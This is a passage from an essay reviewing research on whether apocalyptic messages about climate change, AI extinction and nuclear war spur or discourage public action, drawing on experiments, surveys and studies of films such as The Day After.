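In four of the strategies, participants imagined a future and wrote about it. The future was either a bad one that could follow from failing to deal with climate change or a good one that could follow from acting, and either the participant or a fictional character lived in it. Imagining oneself in the bad future raised intentions more than any other strategy in the tournament. Imagining a fictional character in the bad future also raised intentions, but by less. Neither version of the good future reliably affected intentions.

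This is the best experimental support so far for the view that people act on a danger once they can picture it. Sinclair and colleagues credit two mechanisms, strong emotion and self-efficacy. Imagining oneself in the bad future raised fear, anger and the sense of being at risk. Writing a letter to a child, which came a close second, raised anger, hope and determination, and was one of the two strategies that raised self-efficacy most. The researchers had expected the exercises to work by making climate change feel closer, but the most effective ones didn't do that. Nobody varied anger or self-efficacy separately, so the evidence for these mechanisms is only that such feelings rose alongside intentions.

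In the tournament, telling participants how much carbon various changes would save made them rate those changes as more effective, but it didn't make them intend to do more. This complicates the finding from health research that people need to hear that an action works. One reason may be that the question asked how much an action would help if many people took it. Participants could believe it would help a great deal and still doubt that many others would take it.

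The exercise that worked best also differs from most apocalypse stories. Participants wrote the story themselves, put themselves in it, and knew that the disaster was preventable. This is closer to Noah's performance in mourning clothes than to *The Terminator*. In addition, the researchers measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

### Letters and money

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) used measures closer to practical reform. It tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans and measured political and financial advocacy as well as lifestyle changes. Some of the measured actions were real, since the team delivered participants' letters to their representatives and passed on their donations. In the control group, 65 per cent committed to attending climate marches, 41 per cent wrote a letter, and 22 per cent signed up for a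 climate group's newsletter.

The most consistently effective intervention described campaigns that had succeeded, to build participants' belief in collective efficacy, and told them that activism could make them happier and bring them friends. It raised advocacy aimed at the public by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. Follow-up work suggested that belief in efficacy accounted for most of the effect, though both parts mattered. This result is valuable because the large reviews of health messages couldn't test collective efficacy.

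Gloomier messages also did well. The one that raised donations most was about the ruin of America's national parks. According to the supplement to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, by Goldwert and Vlasceanu, participants saw images of burning sequoias, read that the Old Faithful geyser might dry up, and then considered how sinful it would be to lose such places. This message also raised financial advocacy among Republicans, whom most other messages barely moved. The message that increased letter writing most presented protecting the environment as patriotic. It multiplied the odds of writing a letter by 1.27, which would raise the share of participants who wrote one from 41 to about 47 per cent.

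One intervention told participants that Americans were historically responsible for a large amount of emissions and had an obligation to cut them. It wasn't the most effective message for any kind of advocacy. The team focused mainly on emotions and efficacy beliefs as mechanisms, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading about their country's responsibility made participants feel more responsible themselves.

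In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, participants who received moral arguments recorded civic and political actions at a rate 34 per cent higher than the control group. They recorded at least one action on about 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 for the control group. Many of the actions were small, such as looking up information or talking to a friend, but reform needs people who keep going for weeks, and few other experiments last long enough to observe them. When Goldwert's team tried to contact its participants again after a fortnight, only a quarter replied.

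### Arguing with the advert

Some people respond to a warning by getting angry and thinking of reasons it is wrong. Psychologists call this reactance and explain it as a backlash against someone who seems to be trying to limit one's freedom. In the extended parallel process model, it is one way people control their fear.

In one experiment from *Threatening Messages in Climate Change Communication* (2016), Scharks showed 845 Americans either a frightening climate advert or a paint advert. He measured reactance by combining their anger with the number of objections they wrote down. Among people who saw a climate advert, reactance averaged 1.13 on the political right and 0.49 on the left, compared with about 0.18 among those who saw the paint advert.

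The frightening adverts had no overall effect on support for climate policy. Scharks then split the right-leaning people who saw them into a low-reactance half and a high-reactance half. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, support in the low-reactance half was 0.69 higher than among right-leaning people who saw the paint advert, and support in the high-reactance half was 0.48 lower. He calls the second result a boomerang effect, although it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.077).

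I don't think this comparison shows that anyone changed their mind. Viewers who responded to the advert by writing that climate change is natural probably opposed climate policies before they saw it. The paint group also included people like them, but along with everyone else. Comparing the most hostile half of one group with the whole of another will produce an apparent boomerang effect even if the advert does nothing.

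In another of Scharks's experiments, adding a hopeful message that everyone could work together reduced support for climate policy among right-leaning viewers. Similarly, in the 63-country study, an invitation to join in made the firmest sceptics up to 12 per cent less willing to share climate information. Telling people that they can solve a problem together isn't always reassuring, particularly if they dislike the people they would be working with.

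Wen Wei Loh and Dongning Ren suggested that Sinclair's strategies might also backfire among people who deny climate change. In their *Reply to Loh and Ren* (2025), Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues found no significant backfire from any of the 17 strategies among either very conservative participants or sceptics. Imagining oneself in the bad future raised the intentions of very conservative people too. However, few participants firmly denied climate change, so the study was a weak test of whether the strategies backfire in that group.

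Reactance is a real obstacle to passing laws, but people who think the threat is a hoax haven't disengaged from it.

### The early case against dire messages

The belief that climate warnings backfire owes much to two papers published around 2010. One of them, *"Fear Won't Do It"* (Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, 2009), studied how small groups of people in Britain responded to images and symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention and made the issue seem important, but they also tended to leave people feeling helpless. The paper concluded that fear was generally a poor way to get people personally involved. The research was about engagement and didn't measure whether anyone later did less.

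Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire messages threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that people protect this belief by doubting global warming. Their first experiment used 97 Berkeley undergraduates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, a dire message increased scepticism if it offered no solution and reduced scepticism if it did.

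The second experiment had only 45 participants, so only a very large effect would stand out from chance. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* explains that some participants unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" to strengthen, for a few minutes, their belief in a just world, while others unscrambled sentences suggesting the opposite.

A decade later, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles, Feinberg and colleagues, 2021), the original researchers called their first studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people. The proposal doesn't refute the original finding, but it is a good reason not to base a communication strategy on that finding.

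In a later, large experiment across 63 countries, the doom-and-gloom text didn't lower average belief in climate change, which counts against the simple version of Feinberg and Willer's claim. The claim may still be true of people who believe strongly in a just world, because the team didn't report results for that group separately.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* examined a milder kind of alarm with 10,527 people. Some read that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and others also read that scientists agree this is a crisis. Mentioning the crisis neither helped nor hurt, and neither message directly raised support for public action. The *Statement on AI Risk* is the same type of message, in which experts announce that they agree something is terrible.

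### An ice age at the cinema

Millions of people watched the climate catastrophe film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), and social scientists studied its audiences at the time. In the film, warming shuts down North Atlantic currents, and the surviving Americans flee to Mexico to escape a new ice age. The ice age arrives within days, which climate scientists thought absurd.

*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) surveyed Americans and compared those who had seen the film with those who hadn't. Viewers were more worried about climate change and more inclined to act on it, and they also differed in their political priorities and voting intentions. Critics of apocalypse stories would predict the opposite, but people who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film. Most Americans never saw it, so even a strong effect on viewers would have changed national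 opinion little.

In *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema audiences before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many said they were strongly motivated to act. But they also thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than they had before the film. They had trouble separating the science from the fiction, and the spectacle may have made real forecasts seem fictional.

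The British viewers also didn't know what they could do. A film can leave people more concerned and motivated without knowing how to act. Their inaction a month later would look like apathy, even though the film hadn't caused any. In the film that both studies examined, the disaster has visible human causes and most of the main characters survive. A film in which a machine kills everyone might affect its audience differently.

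### Where AI differs

People can already see some effects of climate change, such as floods and heatwaves, so a story about future warming builds on something they know. The case for extinction from AI still depends mostly on argument, and a reader who finds the story far-fetched will see less in daily life that might change her mind.

The causes of climate change are also settled. According to the 27-country paper, between 97 and 99.9 per cent of the peer-reviewed literature supports the conclusion that humans are changing the climate. AI experts have no comparable agreement that their technology might end humanity, let alone on how, and anyone who wants to reject the warning can find an expert who rejects it. That could make reactance to AI warnings easier. But much of the reactance to climate messages comes from one side of politics, and it may not take the same form with AI, where the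 parties' positions are less fixed.

Climate campaigners can ask people to drive less or eat less meat, but AI campaigners have no equivalent actions to suggest. This is a disadvantage if people need an easy first step. It may also be useful, because Goldwert and colleagues cite research in which presenting climate change as a matter of individual behaviour made people feel helpless and worry that others would free-ride.

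People can take the same political actions on AI as on climate change. A letter to the council about school software takes as long to write as one about bus lanes, and people are more likely to write it if they know of a similar campaign that won. AI campaigners have fewer victories to cite. The results on fatalism apply less well to AI, because the climate experiments mostly described disasters that people could still prevent or limit. None of the leading interventions told participants that catastrophe was certain.

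## What surveys show about belief in catastrophe and willingness to act

Researchers chose what participants read in the experiments on AI and climate messages, but most people choose their own stories, and many already have an idea of how the world will end. Surveys of these beliefs provide evidence on whether people who expect a catastrophe give it priority, think anyone can prevent it, and want something done. Pollsters have asked specifically about extinction from AI, mostly since the warnings of 2023, but the most detailed surveys are about the end of the world in general or about climate change.

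### How many people expect the end

*End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) reports six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a preregistered survey of 1,409 Americans. The team recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Felton's *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (2026) reports that 28.9 per cent overall agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Because the team set out to include all six groups, this figure isn't a direct estimate for the whole country, though national polls have produced similar figures.

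Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people to estimate the percentage chance of human extinction within a century. In two surveys, the median American said 5 per cent. The averages were much higher, at 20 and 15 per cent, because some people gave very large numbers. The median Chinese respondent said 15 per cent, but the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

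Answers vary with the question asked. *Many fear the worst for humanity*, by Randle and Richard Eckersley, describes their 2015 survey of more than 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Twenty-four per cent put the risk of humanity being wiped out within a century at 50 per cent or more, and 54 per cent put the risk of "our way of life" ending that high. Yet Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1 per cent of participants expected extinction within 100 years.

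People also mean different things by "the end of the world". In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Matthew Billet says that some have extinction in mind, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some a comet that destroys the planet. Someone waiting for the Last Judgement and someone worried about nuclear war can therefore give the same survey answer. Randle and Eckersley interpreted their respondents' figures more as a sign of general fear and uncertainty than as considered estimates, which fits Levy's point that people can hold such beliefs loosely.

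### Five beliefs about the end

Billet's team suspected that people who agree about when the world will end may disagree about other aspects of it, so they wrote a 25-question scale with five dimensions. In the main survey, they also randomly assigned each participant one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (which included AI). Participants judged how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it.

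The table draws on Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026); *Apocalypse now?*, a release from Billet's university, UC Irvine; and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

| Dimension | What it measures | People with higher scores tended to |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | see global risks as more severe and support extreme action more |
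| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | see global risks as more severe and, according to UC Irvine, support extreme action more |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | support extreme action less |
| Personal control | How much influence one has over it | tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be a good thing | tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |

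People who thought the end was near wanted more done about nuclear war or AI. This is awkward for critics of apocalypse stories, because those people should have wanted less done if expecting the end made people give up. StudyFinds adds that the beliefs on the scale are distinct from fatalism, so someone can expect the end soon without thinking that nothing will change it.

People who thought humans would cause the end of the world also took global risks more seriously. It is less certain that they wanted more done about those risks. UC Irvine and Felton report that they did, while Petrova and StudyFinds mention only the link with perceived risk.

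Those who expected God to end the world were less willing to support extreme action, which makes sense if they believed people could not prevent it. But belief in the end times doesn't always make people indifferent. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on such beliefs and climate attitudes as mixed, and cites research on young evangelicals for whom the apocalypse could mean renewal instead of destruction.

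An AI apocalypse story could resemble either kind of belief. In a story about companies that choose to build a dangerous machine, humans cause the disaster. If the machine is all-powerful and its arrival inevitable, its role is roughly that of God in a prophecy, as Thelot's comparison with religious accounts suggests. The scale doesn't measure belief in machines as a cause, so nobody knows whether readers of the second kind of story respond as believers in a divine cause do. If they do, the hidden agency argument is stronger than experiments have so far been able to show.

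Personal control is the dimension closest to self-efficacy. People who felt they had some influence over the end of the world were more willing to accept dramatic government and economic interventions, but also more willing to tolerate the risk. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a part to play, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. Such people may find the prospect of an apocalypse partly comforting.

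These links are moderate. According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16 per cent in how much risk they would tolerate. Those are large shares for such beliefs, but they leave more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. StudyFinds compares the 15 per cent with a figure of less than 6 per cent for political conservatism. The comparison is misleading because the second figure is the share of variation in end-of-world beliefs that conservatism explains, not the share of variation in perceived risk.

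### Martial law is not an audit

The survey offered three extreme actions, which Felton quotes from the paper: devoting 10 per cent of American GDP to the risk, instituting martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order". The first would cost roughly three times what the country spends on defence.

None of these is practical reform. Imagine a retired civil servant who fears that AI will kill everyone and has written to her senator six times about safety audits. She might well refuse all three, and in this survey she would look as passive as someone who is leaving the matter to God. A man who wants the army to shut the laboratories tomorrow, and has never heard of an audit, would look like the concerned citizen. (Agreeing to a revolution in a questionnaire is also a long way from attacking an AI company.)

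People who thought the end of the world would be good were more likely to support extreme action against global risks. This puzzled the researchers, as one might expect such people to sit back and wait. The choice of measures may help explain the result, because someone who hopes to see the present order swept away has an obvious reason to say yes to overthrowing it. Billet's team found that religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking didn't explain the result, which is consistent with this interpretation, since people can want to start again from nothing without being fundamentalists or conspiracy theorists.

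The survey is therefore good evidence that people who expect the end soon are still interested in preventing disasters. But it provides little evidence about their patience, because frightened people unwilling to wait for slow measures would give the same answers. Such impatience is one way apocalypse stories could harm reform.

### Sixth out of eight

Coleman and colleagues studied the link between believing in a danger and giving it priority. About two thirds of their American participants said human extinction within a century would be bad, and around 7 per cent said it would be good. Of 185 Americans surveyed in July 2022, 92 per cent thought humanity could at least slightly reduce the risk.

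In the same survey, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant wanted 11 per cent of the world's income spent on it and guessed that the actual figure was 2 per cent.

Support for preventing extinction fell when people had to weigh it against other issues. In March 2024, another 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. Extinction came sixth overall, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. But people disagreed widely about where it belonged. The ranks they gave extinction had a standard deviation of 2.73, compared with about 2.29 if everyone had ranked it at random, so many people must have put it near the bottom and many others near the top.

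The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. In the American survey, 71 per cent of people set a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, so by their own standard extinction didn't deserve top priority. But 63 per cent of the same sample had agreed that it did, so at least a third must have contradicted themselves.

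Coleman and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people would rank extinction higher if they thought about it more in terms of expected value. Expected value is calculated by multiplying how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability. For example, a 30 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is, on average, 2.4 billion deaths.

In the first study, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Half of them had just answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The researchers hoped this comparison would make clear how much worse extinction would be. It lowered the median threshold to 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. Participants then chose whether to spend limited resources on extinction risks or on another issue (healthcare, education,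 law and order, transport or homelessness), using a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the other issue) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction). The comparison had no clear effect on these choices. The groups averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment gave some of its 568 participants a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes in expected value, meant to make them take unlikely disasters seriously. They learned, for example, why it can be worth preparing for a volcanic eruption that probably won't happen but could kill thousands. Most understood the lesson, with 85 per cent getting at least two of three practice questions right. It didn't change their thresholds or priorities, but it lowered their estimate of the risk, from a median of 12 per cent in the control group to 5 per cent. As a result, 77 per cent of those who took the lesson thought extinction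 was too unlikely to be the top priority, compared with 61 per cent of the control group.

Coleman and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. The control groups averaged 0.54 in the first experiment, leaning towards extinction, and −0.68 in the second, leaning towards the other issues. Both groups were Americans from the same website, surveyed two months apart. Some difference between the two surveys seems to have moved the average by more than a point, while neither the city question nor the lesson moved it by more than a tenth of a point.

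Participants in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it happened, which may have made extinction more vivid to them. Those in the second had just estimated how likely extinction was, which may have made it less vivid. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) questioned another American sample, who leaned towards saying that preventing extinction deserved funding more than education, healthcare or social security did. People's priorities seem to depend on how the question is worded, even if calculations don't change them.

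Participants in these surveys didn't read any apocalypse stories, so the results can't show whether such stories change how people rank extinction. But they show that giving extinction a low priority is weak evidence of disengagement. A person who puts healthcare first may be just as concerned about extinction as before, and Coleman and colleagues accept that many people may care more about relieving suffering now than about protecting the distant future.

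### Looking after one's own

Randle and Eckersley asked more directly how people respond to the prospect of disaster. They gave respondents statements representing three attitudes:

- 78 per cent agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future, which the researchers classed as activism.
- 48 per cent agreed that the outlook is so grim that people have to put themselves and their loved ones first, which they classed as nihilism.
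- 36 per cent agreed that we face a final conflict between good and evil, which they classed as fundamentalism. Among Americans it was 47 per cent.

People could agree with more than one statement, and at least 26 per cent must have agreed with both the activist and the nihilist ones, because the two figures add up to 126 per cent. Agreeing with both isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a person can move their savings somewhere safe and also go to a march. The activist statement is also easy to agree with, because saying that "we" need to transform our way of life commits nobody to doing anything, and few people would want to say the opposite.

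"Nihilism" is a harsh label for wanting to look after one's family. Still, the statement is close to what people in Trippenbach's focus groups said about AI and work, where they saw retraining as their own duty. Someone who agrees with the statement may feel very responsible, but for their family rather than for the law.

The percentages cover everyone surveyed, so they don't show whether people who thought extinction likely were more drawn to activism or to nihilism than the rest. Randle and Eckersley feared that losing hope would erode people's faith in society and affect their sense of their roles and responsibilities. Their interpretation may be right, but the three statements don't test it.

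### Who would join a blockade

In *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren (2024) compared the danger people saw in climate change with what they said they would do about it. They ran two surveys and two experiments in Germany with 1,027 people, most of them young women on the political left. Although the research is about climate activism, most survey participants were not activists, and the average score for identifying as one was below the midpoint of the scale.

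The researchers distinguished the risk of doing nothing from the risk of acting. They called the first existential, though it was milder than human extinction. They asked respondents how likely climate change was to cause species to go extinct and how likely it was to harm people's lives in the coming years. The risk of acting was political, meaning the chance of arrest or police violence at a protest.

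In the first survey, people who rated the existential risk one point higher on a five-point scale were 0.34 points more willing to take part in climate action, after the team adjusted for their other answers. Identifying as an activist mattered more, at 0.64 points. Believing that the group could be effective, or that one's own contribution to it could be, made no reliable difference. This is surprising given the health research and Goldwert's experiment, but people who identify with activists probably already think that joint action works, so adjusting for identity could hide some of the effect of efficacy.

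In the second survey, people who perceived more existential risk were more willing to join organisations, demonstrate or teach others about the environment (0.33 points), which are all closer to practical reform than martial law is. The link with willingness to take part in occupations, blockades and property damage was weaker (0.12) and could be due to chance.

People who expected arrest or violence were more willing to take these confrontational actions (0.17). Uysal and colleagues suggest that people who expect rough treatment whatever they do may decide to use the tactics they think most effective. Another possibility is that the willingness comes first. People already willing to join a blockade may take "action against the climate crisis" to mean blocking a factory, and so expect the police to arrest them, while people who imagine a peaceful rally don't.

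The team then tried to test cause and effect in two experiments. In one, 182 people read invented newspaper articles in which the climate outlook was either worse or better than scientists had expected, and in which protests were either dangerous or safe. People who read the gloomy climate article rated the danger at 3.93 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.87 for the optimistic one, a difference too small to show what a rise in perceived danger would do. The articles about protests changed how risky people thought protesting was, but not their willingness to take part. Across both experiments, the team found no causal link between perceived risk and willingness to act.

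### How a harmful story could look helpful

People who already want to act may seek out dire stories about the future. A survey can then show that people who believe in catastrophe are more active, even if the stories have no effect on action or reduce it.

Suppose that 20 people in a town of 100 join most causes and the other 80 join none. Sixteen of the 80 read books about AI wiping out humanity, and so do 12 of the joiners, because they read about every danger. The books change nobody's behaviour. A survey would still find that 43 per cent of readers (12 of 28) are active in some cause, compared with 11 per cent of non-readers (8 of 72).

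Now suppose the books convince three of the twelve joiners that effort is pointless, and those three stop. Nine of the 28 readers would still be active, or 32 per cent, which is almost three times the rate among non-readers. A survey would make the books seem to encourage people to join, even though they had led three people to quit. The bias could also go the other way, if people who had already given up were most attracted to bleak books.

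Billet's team adjusted for several traits that could have produced a misleading link, including neuroticism and political conservatism. But researchers can adjust only for traits they have measured, and a general readiness to join in is hard to measure well. Following the same people for several years would help show whether the belief or the activity came first. Still, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that expecting the end usually makes people indifferent. That could be true only if the people who expect the end soon were unusually keen on drastic action to begin with, and then became less so.

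### Who could act and who should

Coleman and colleagues asked their 251 American participants how far various actors "could, if they wanted" meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction. Governments averaged 5.78 on a scale from 1 to 7, for-profit companies 4.87, social movements 3.99, non-profit organisations 3.90 and influential individuals 3.89. Typical individual citizens came last, at 3.04.

These figures don't show that the public has left everything to the authorities, though a critic of apocalypse stories might read them that way. The question was about power, and participants were right that governments have more of it than they do. A government, unlike a school secretary, can ban a dangerous experiment. Ruth could give governments a seven and herself a two and still believe it is her job to write to her council, because she knows who has the power and wants them to use it, while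 someone else could give the same two answers and conclude that the matter doesn't concern him.

Participants rated social movements almost a full point higher than citizens, even though movements consist of ordinary citizens. This suggests that many people see a difference between what they can do alone and what they can do together. Even so, participants rated companies well above movements. If AI campaigners want people to join, it may be more urgent to persuade them that governments listen to the public than that governments matter.

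Surveys offer less evidence about whether people feel a duty to act. The closest measure is from a 2019 study by Schubert and colleagues, in which 183 Americans rated the moral obligation to prevent human extinction at 5.69 out of 7 on average. A different group later rated the power of citizens at 3.04, so the two results can't show how these beliefs combine in one person. It is also easier to accept an obligation on behalf of humanity than to accept a personal share of it, such as attending a council meeting. But the figure makes it unlikely that most people think nobody has a duty to prevent extinction.

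A single survey can't show that people have come to feel less responsible, because it measures them only once. The critics would have evidence if people's sense of their own duty fell after they encountered an apocalypse story, while their view of what governments could do stayed the same. ORI's *The End of the World* describes an American project, due to run until April 2028, with planned nationally representative surveys and experiments with messages about human extinction. Its researchers intend to measure how much people think needs doing and which policies they prefer, and they could also ask who people think is responsible for acting.

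## What studies of nuclear war films and campaigns found

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the surrounding countryside, and the collapse of everything the survivors depend on. ABC had announced the date well in advance, so researchers could question people before and after the film. They measured salience, efficacy, views on policy and willingness to act, but seldom asked viewers whether preventing a nuclear war was partly their responsibility.

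### What people expected of the film

The main characters include a doctor, a farming family and an airman who leaves his missile silo to look for his wife. By the end, squatters have killed the farmer, radiation has killed or is killing most of the others, and the doctor is weeping in the ruins of his home. In *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, a history of how Americans received the film, Overpeck (2012) points out that no character takes a political position or even hints at opposing nuclear weapons. The film showed viewers what a war would do to families like theirs without showing anyone trying to prevent one.

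Campaigners for a nuclear freeze tried to supply what was missing. They wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals, a partial measure that would have left existing weapons in place. Freeze groups got advance copies of the film, arranged viewing parties and wrote a manual for members who might have to face reporters. One campaigner boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Another group wanted to advertise a phone number for viewers, but ABC refused to show the advert during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

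President Reagan's supporters expected the film to do harm. William Rusher, publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". David Gergen, the White House communications director, thought many viewers would feel hopeless, and complained that it didn't address how to prevent a nuclear war. Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of anti-nuclear doctors, kept the next day free for distraught viewers.

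*Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) found that the film hadn't been very upsetting overall, based on telephone interviews with parents of children aged 3 to 18 on the night after the broadcast. As predicted, older children were more upset than younger ones, presumably because they better understood what the explosions meant. Some viewers found the film hard to bear, and a few left the room during the attack, but helplines received few calls and there was no sign of mass panic.

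### Two surveys with different answers

*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams et al., 1984) reports a telephone survey of 510 people around the country before the film and 418 after it, all on the evening of the broadcast. Support for a mutual freeze and opposition to disarming alone didn't change. Neither did viewers' beliefs about how likely a nuclear war was or how bad it would be.

The one clear change favoured Reagan. Interviewers asked whether he or Walter Mondale, who was running for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. The share who declined to name either man rose from nearly 47 per cent before the film to 58 per cent after it. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), by the same team, called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect and concluded that the film hadn't mobilised a new crusade against nuclear weapons.

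This result fits Swyngedouw's prediction that people who hear of a universal threat will leave it to those in charge. But an interview that ABC broadcast straight after the film could explain it more simply. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, said in it that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy had rested on this for decades. Some of the people who answered the telephone late that evening may have just heard him.

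*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) describes a household survey that had different results. People answered questions two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. The second time, they thought about nuclear war more, believed they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive it, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak call these reactions "depressive". Yet people were also more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

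Critics of apocalypse stories would expect the fall in efficacy but not the rise in willingness to act. The two changes may have occurred in different people, with many feeling slightly more helpless while a few decided to join something. Both changes could also happen in one person. Rogers's original formula multiplies threat by efficacy, so if someone's sense of threat rises from 4 to 8 while her sense of efficacy falls from 5 to 4, her motivation rises from 20 to 32. Saying you will act is also easier than acting, as Battiston's experiment with petitions showed.

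### Why the studies disagree

Timing probably explains some of the difference. By the evening of the broadcast, people in Adams's "before" group had already seen weeks of magazine covers and political argument, so their answers would have included any effect of the publicity. Schofield and Pavelchak began earlier and found many of the same changes in people who never saw the film. The national argument about *The Day After* may have affected people as much as the film itself.

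The changes among non-viewers also make the result harder to interpret, because other events could have caused them. Three days after the broadcast, for example, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe, which gave people questioned later a new reason to feel gloomy about nuclear war, whether or not they had seen the film.

Adams's survey was also too small to detect modest changes. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, reported that about 77 per cent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze. With 510 people surveyed before the film and 418 after it, a change of less than about five percentage points in that figure could easily be due to chance. If the film had persuaded three in every hundred viewers, or about three million people, the survey would probably have missed the change.

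Still, many researchers besides Adams found no change of this kind. Fiske cites more than a dozen reports on *The Day After*, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country, and none found an effect on views about nuclear policy. The film did make nuclear war more prominent in people's minds, but this wore off within weeks. Fiske also reports that political efficacy, people's sense that they can influence politics, hardly changed. This conflicts with Schofield and Pavelchak's finding three years later, so the evidence that the film made people feel powerless is weaker than their survey alone suggests.

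Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Fiske argues that when an issue becomes salient, people lean further the way they already leaned. Overpeck describes two families whom a television news programme interviewed about the film. The Levys, who supported nuclear deterrence, thought it was propaganda meant to condition Americans to disarm, while the Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought it was a slap in the face for the complacent. If both families became equally more certain, the average opinion of the four adults would not change.

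An experiment by McClenney and Neiss found opposite effects in men and women. They gave people a frightening message about nuclear arms, a message meant to raise their sense of efficacy, or information alone, and then measured activism. Men who received the frightening message were less likely to act than men in the other two groups, while women who received it were more likely. Opposite effects like these could cancel out in a survey that didn't separate the sexes.

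McClenney and Neiss suggest that men learn to respond to fear in a "macho" way, but a difference between men and women in a single experiment could also be due to chance. Tannenbaum's team later compared fear appeals by the sex of the audience and found no group in which the appeals reliably backfired.

The dissertation behind the experiment, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, also studied *The Day After* itself and found that watching it had no effect. People who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch, so viewers might have been more active than non-viewers even if the film changed nothing. The study is unusual in measuring perceived responsibility, but it treated this as a possible influence on whether people watched or acted, not as something the film might change. The direct influences it reports on people's intentions are denial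 and a sense of power over political events.

There is little evidence of what people actually did. ABC received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. Overpeck reports that the White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls, but Fiske says there was no flood of calls or letters to the White House, Congress or the networks. People did contact anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. Some of them might have joined later, but most of the studies ended too early to tell.

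### Numb or uninvolved

By the early 1980s many activists thought psychic numbing explained why so few people joined them. Robert Jay Lifton had developed the idea from interviews with Hiroshima survivors, who had stopped feeling in order to carry on, and then applied it to people living with only the prospect of nuclear war. As Boyer (1984) explains in *From Activism to Apathy*, Lifton reasoned that people ordinarily come to terms with death by expecting something of themselves to live on, such as their children, their work or the natural world. A nuclear war could destroy all of these. Lifton thought people couldn't face this, so they deadened their feelings about it and went on with their lives as usual.

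Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti drew practical advice from this idea in a 1986 article for the anti-nuclear movement. They accepted that the scarier message had worked better in most experiments. But the people in those experiments had started out calm, and needed some fear to make them care about their teeth or seat belts. Sandman and Valenti thought the public had gone beyond fear of nuclear war and become numb. They argued that if someone in a burning house denies that there is a fire, describing the flames will only deepen the denial.

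They recommended appealing to anger, love, hope and action instead. Anger at the people responsible for the arms race directs attention outwards rather than inwards, as guilt and depression do. Love gives people something to protect. Hope included efficacy, a sense of moral responsibility and a picture of the world the movement wanted. In practice, action comes first, because people who have signed a petition, even out of politeness, become more willing to read the leaflet that justifies it. Activists had already begun to doubt that fear worked. Some had given speeches, known as "bombing runs", that described a warhead exploding over the audience's own town. The director of Physicians for Social Responsibility said the time for such speeches had passed when someone interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

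This is sensible advice, but it doesn't depend on anyone being numb, and the person who interrupted the speech certainly wasn't. The theory is also hard to test, because people who say they aren't frightened may be numb. Sandman and Valenti called their own view of whom frightening speeches help and whom they harm a "wager".

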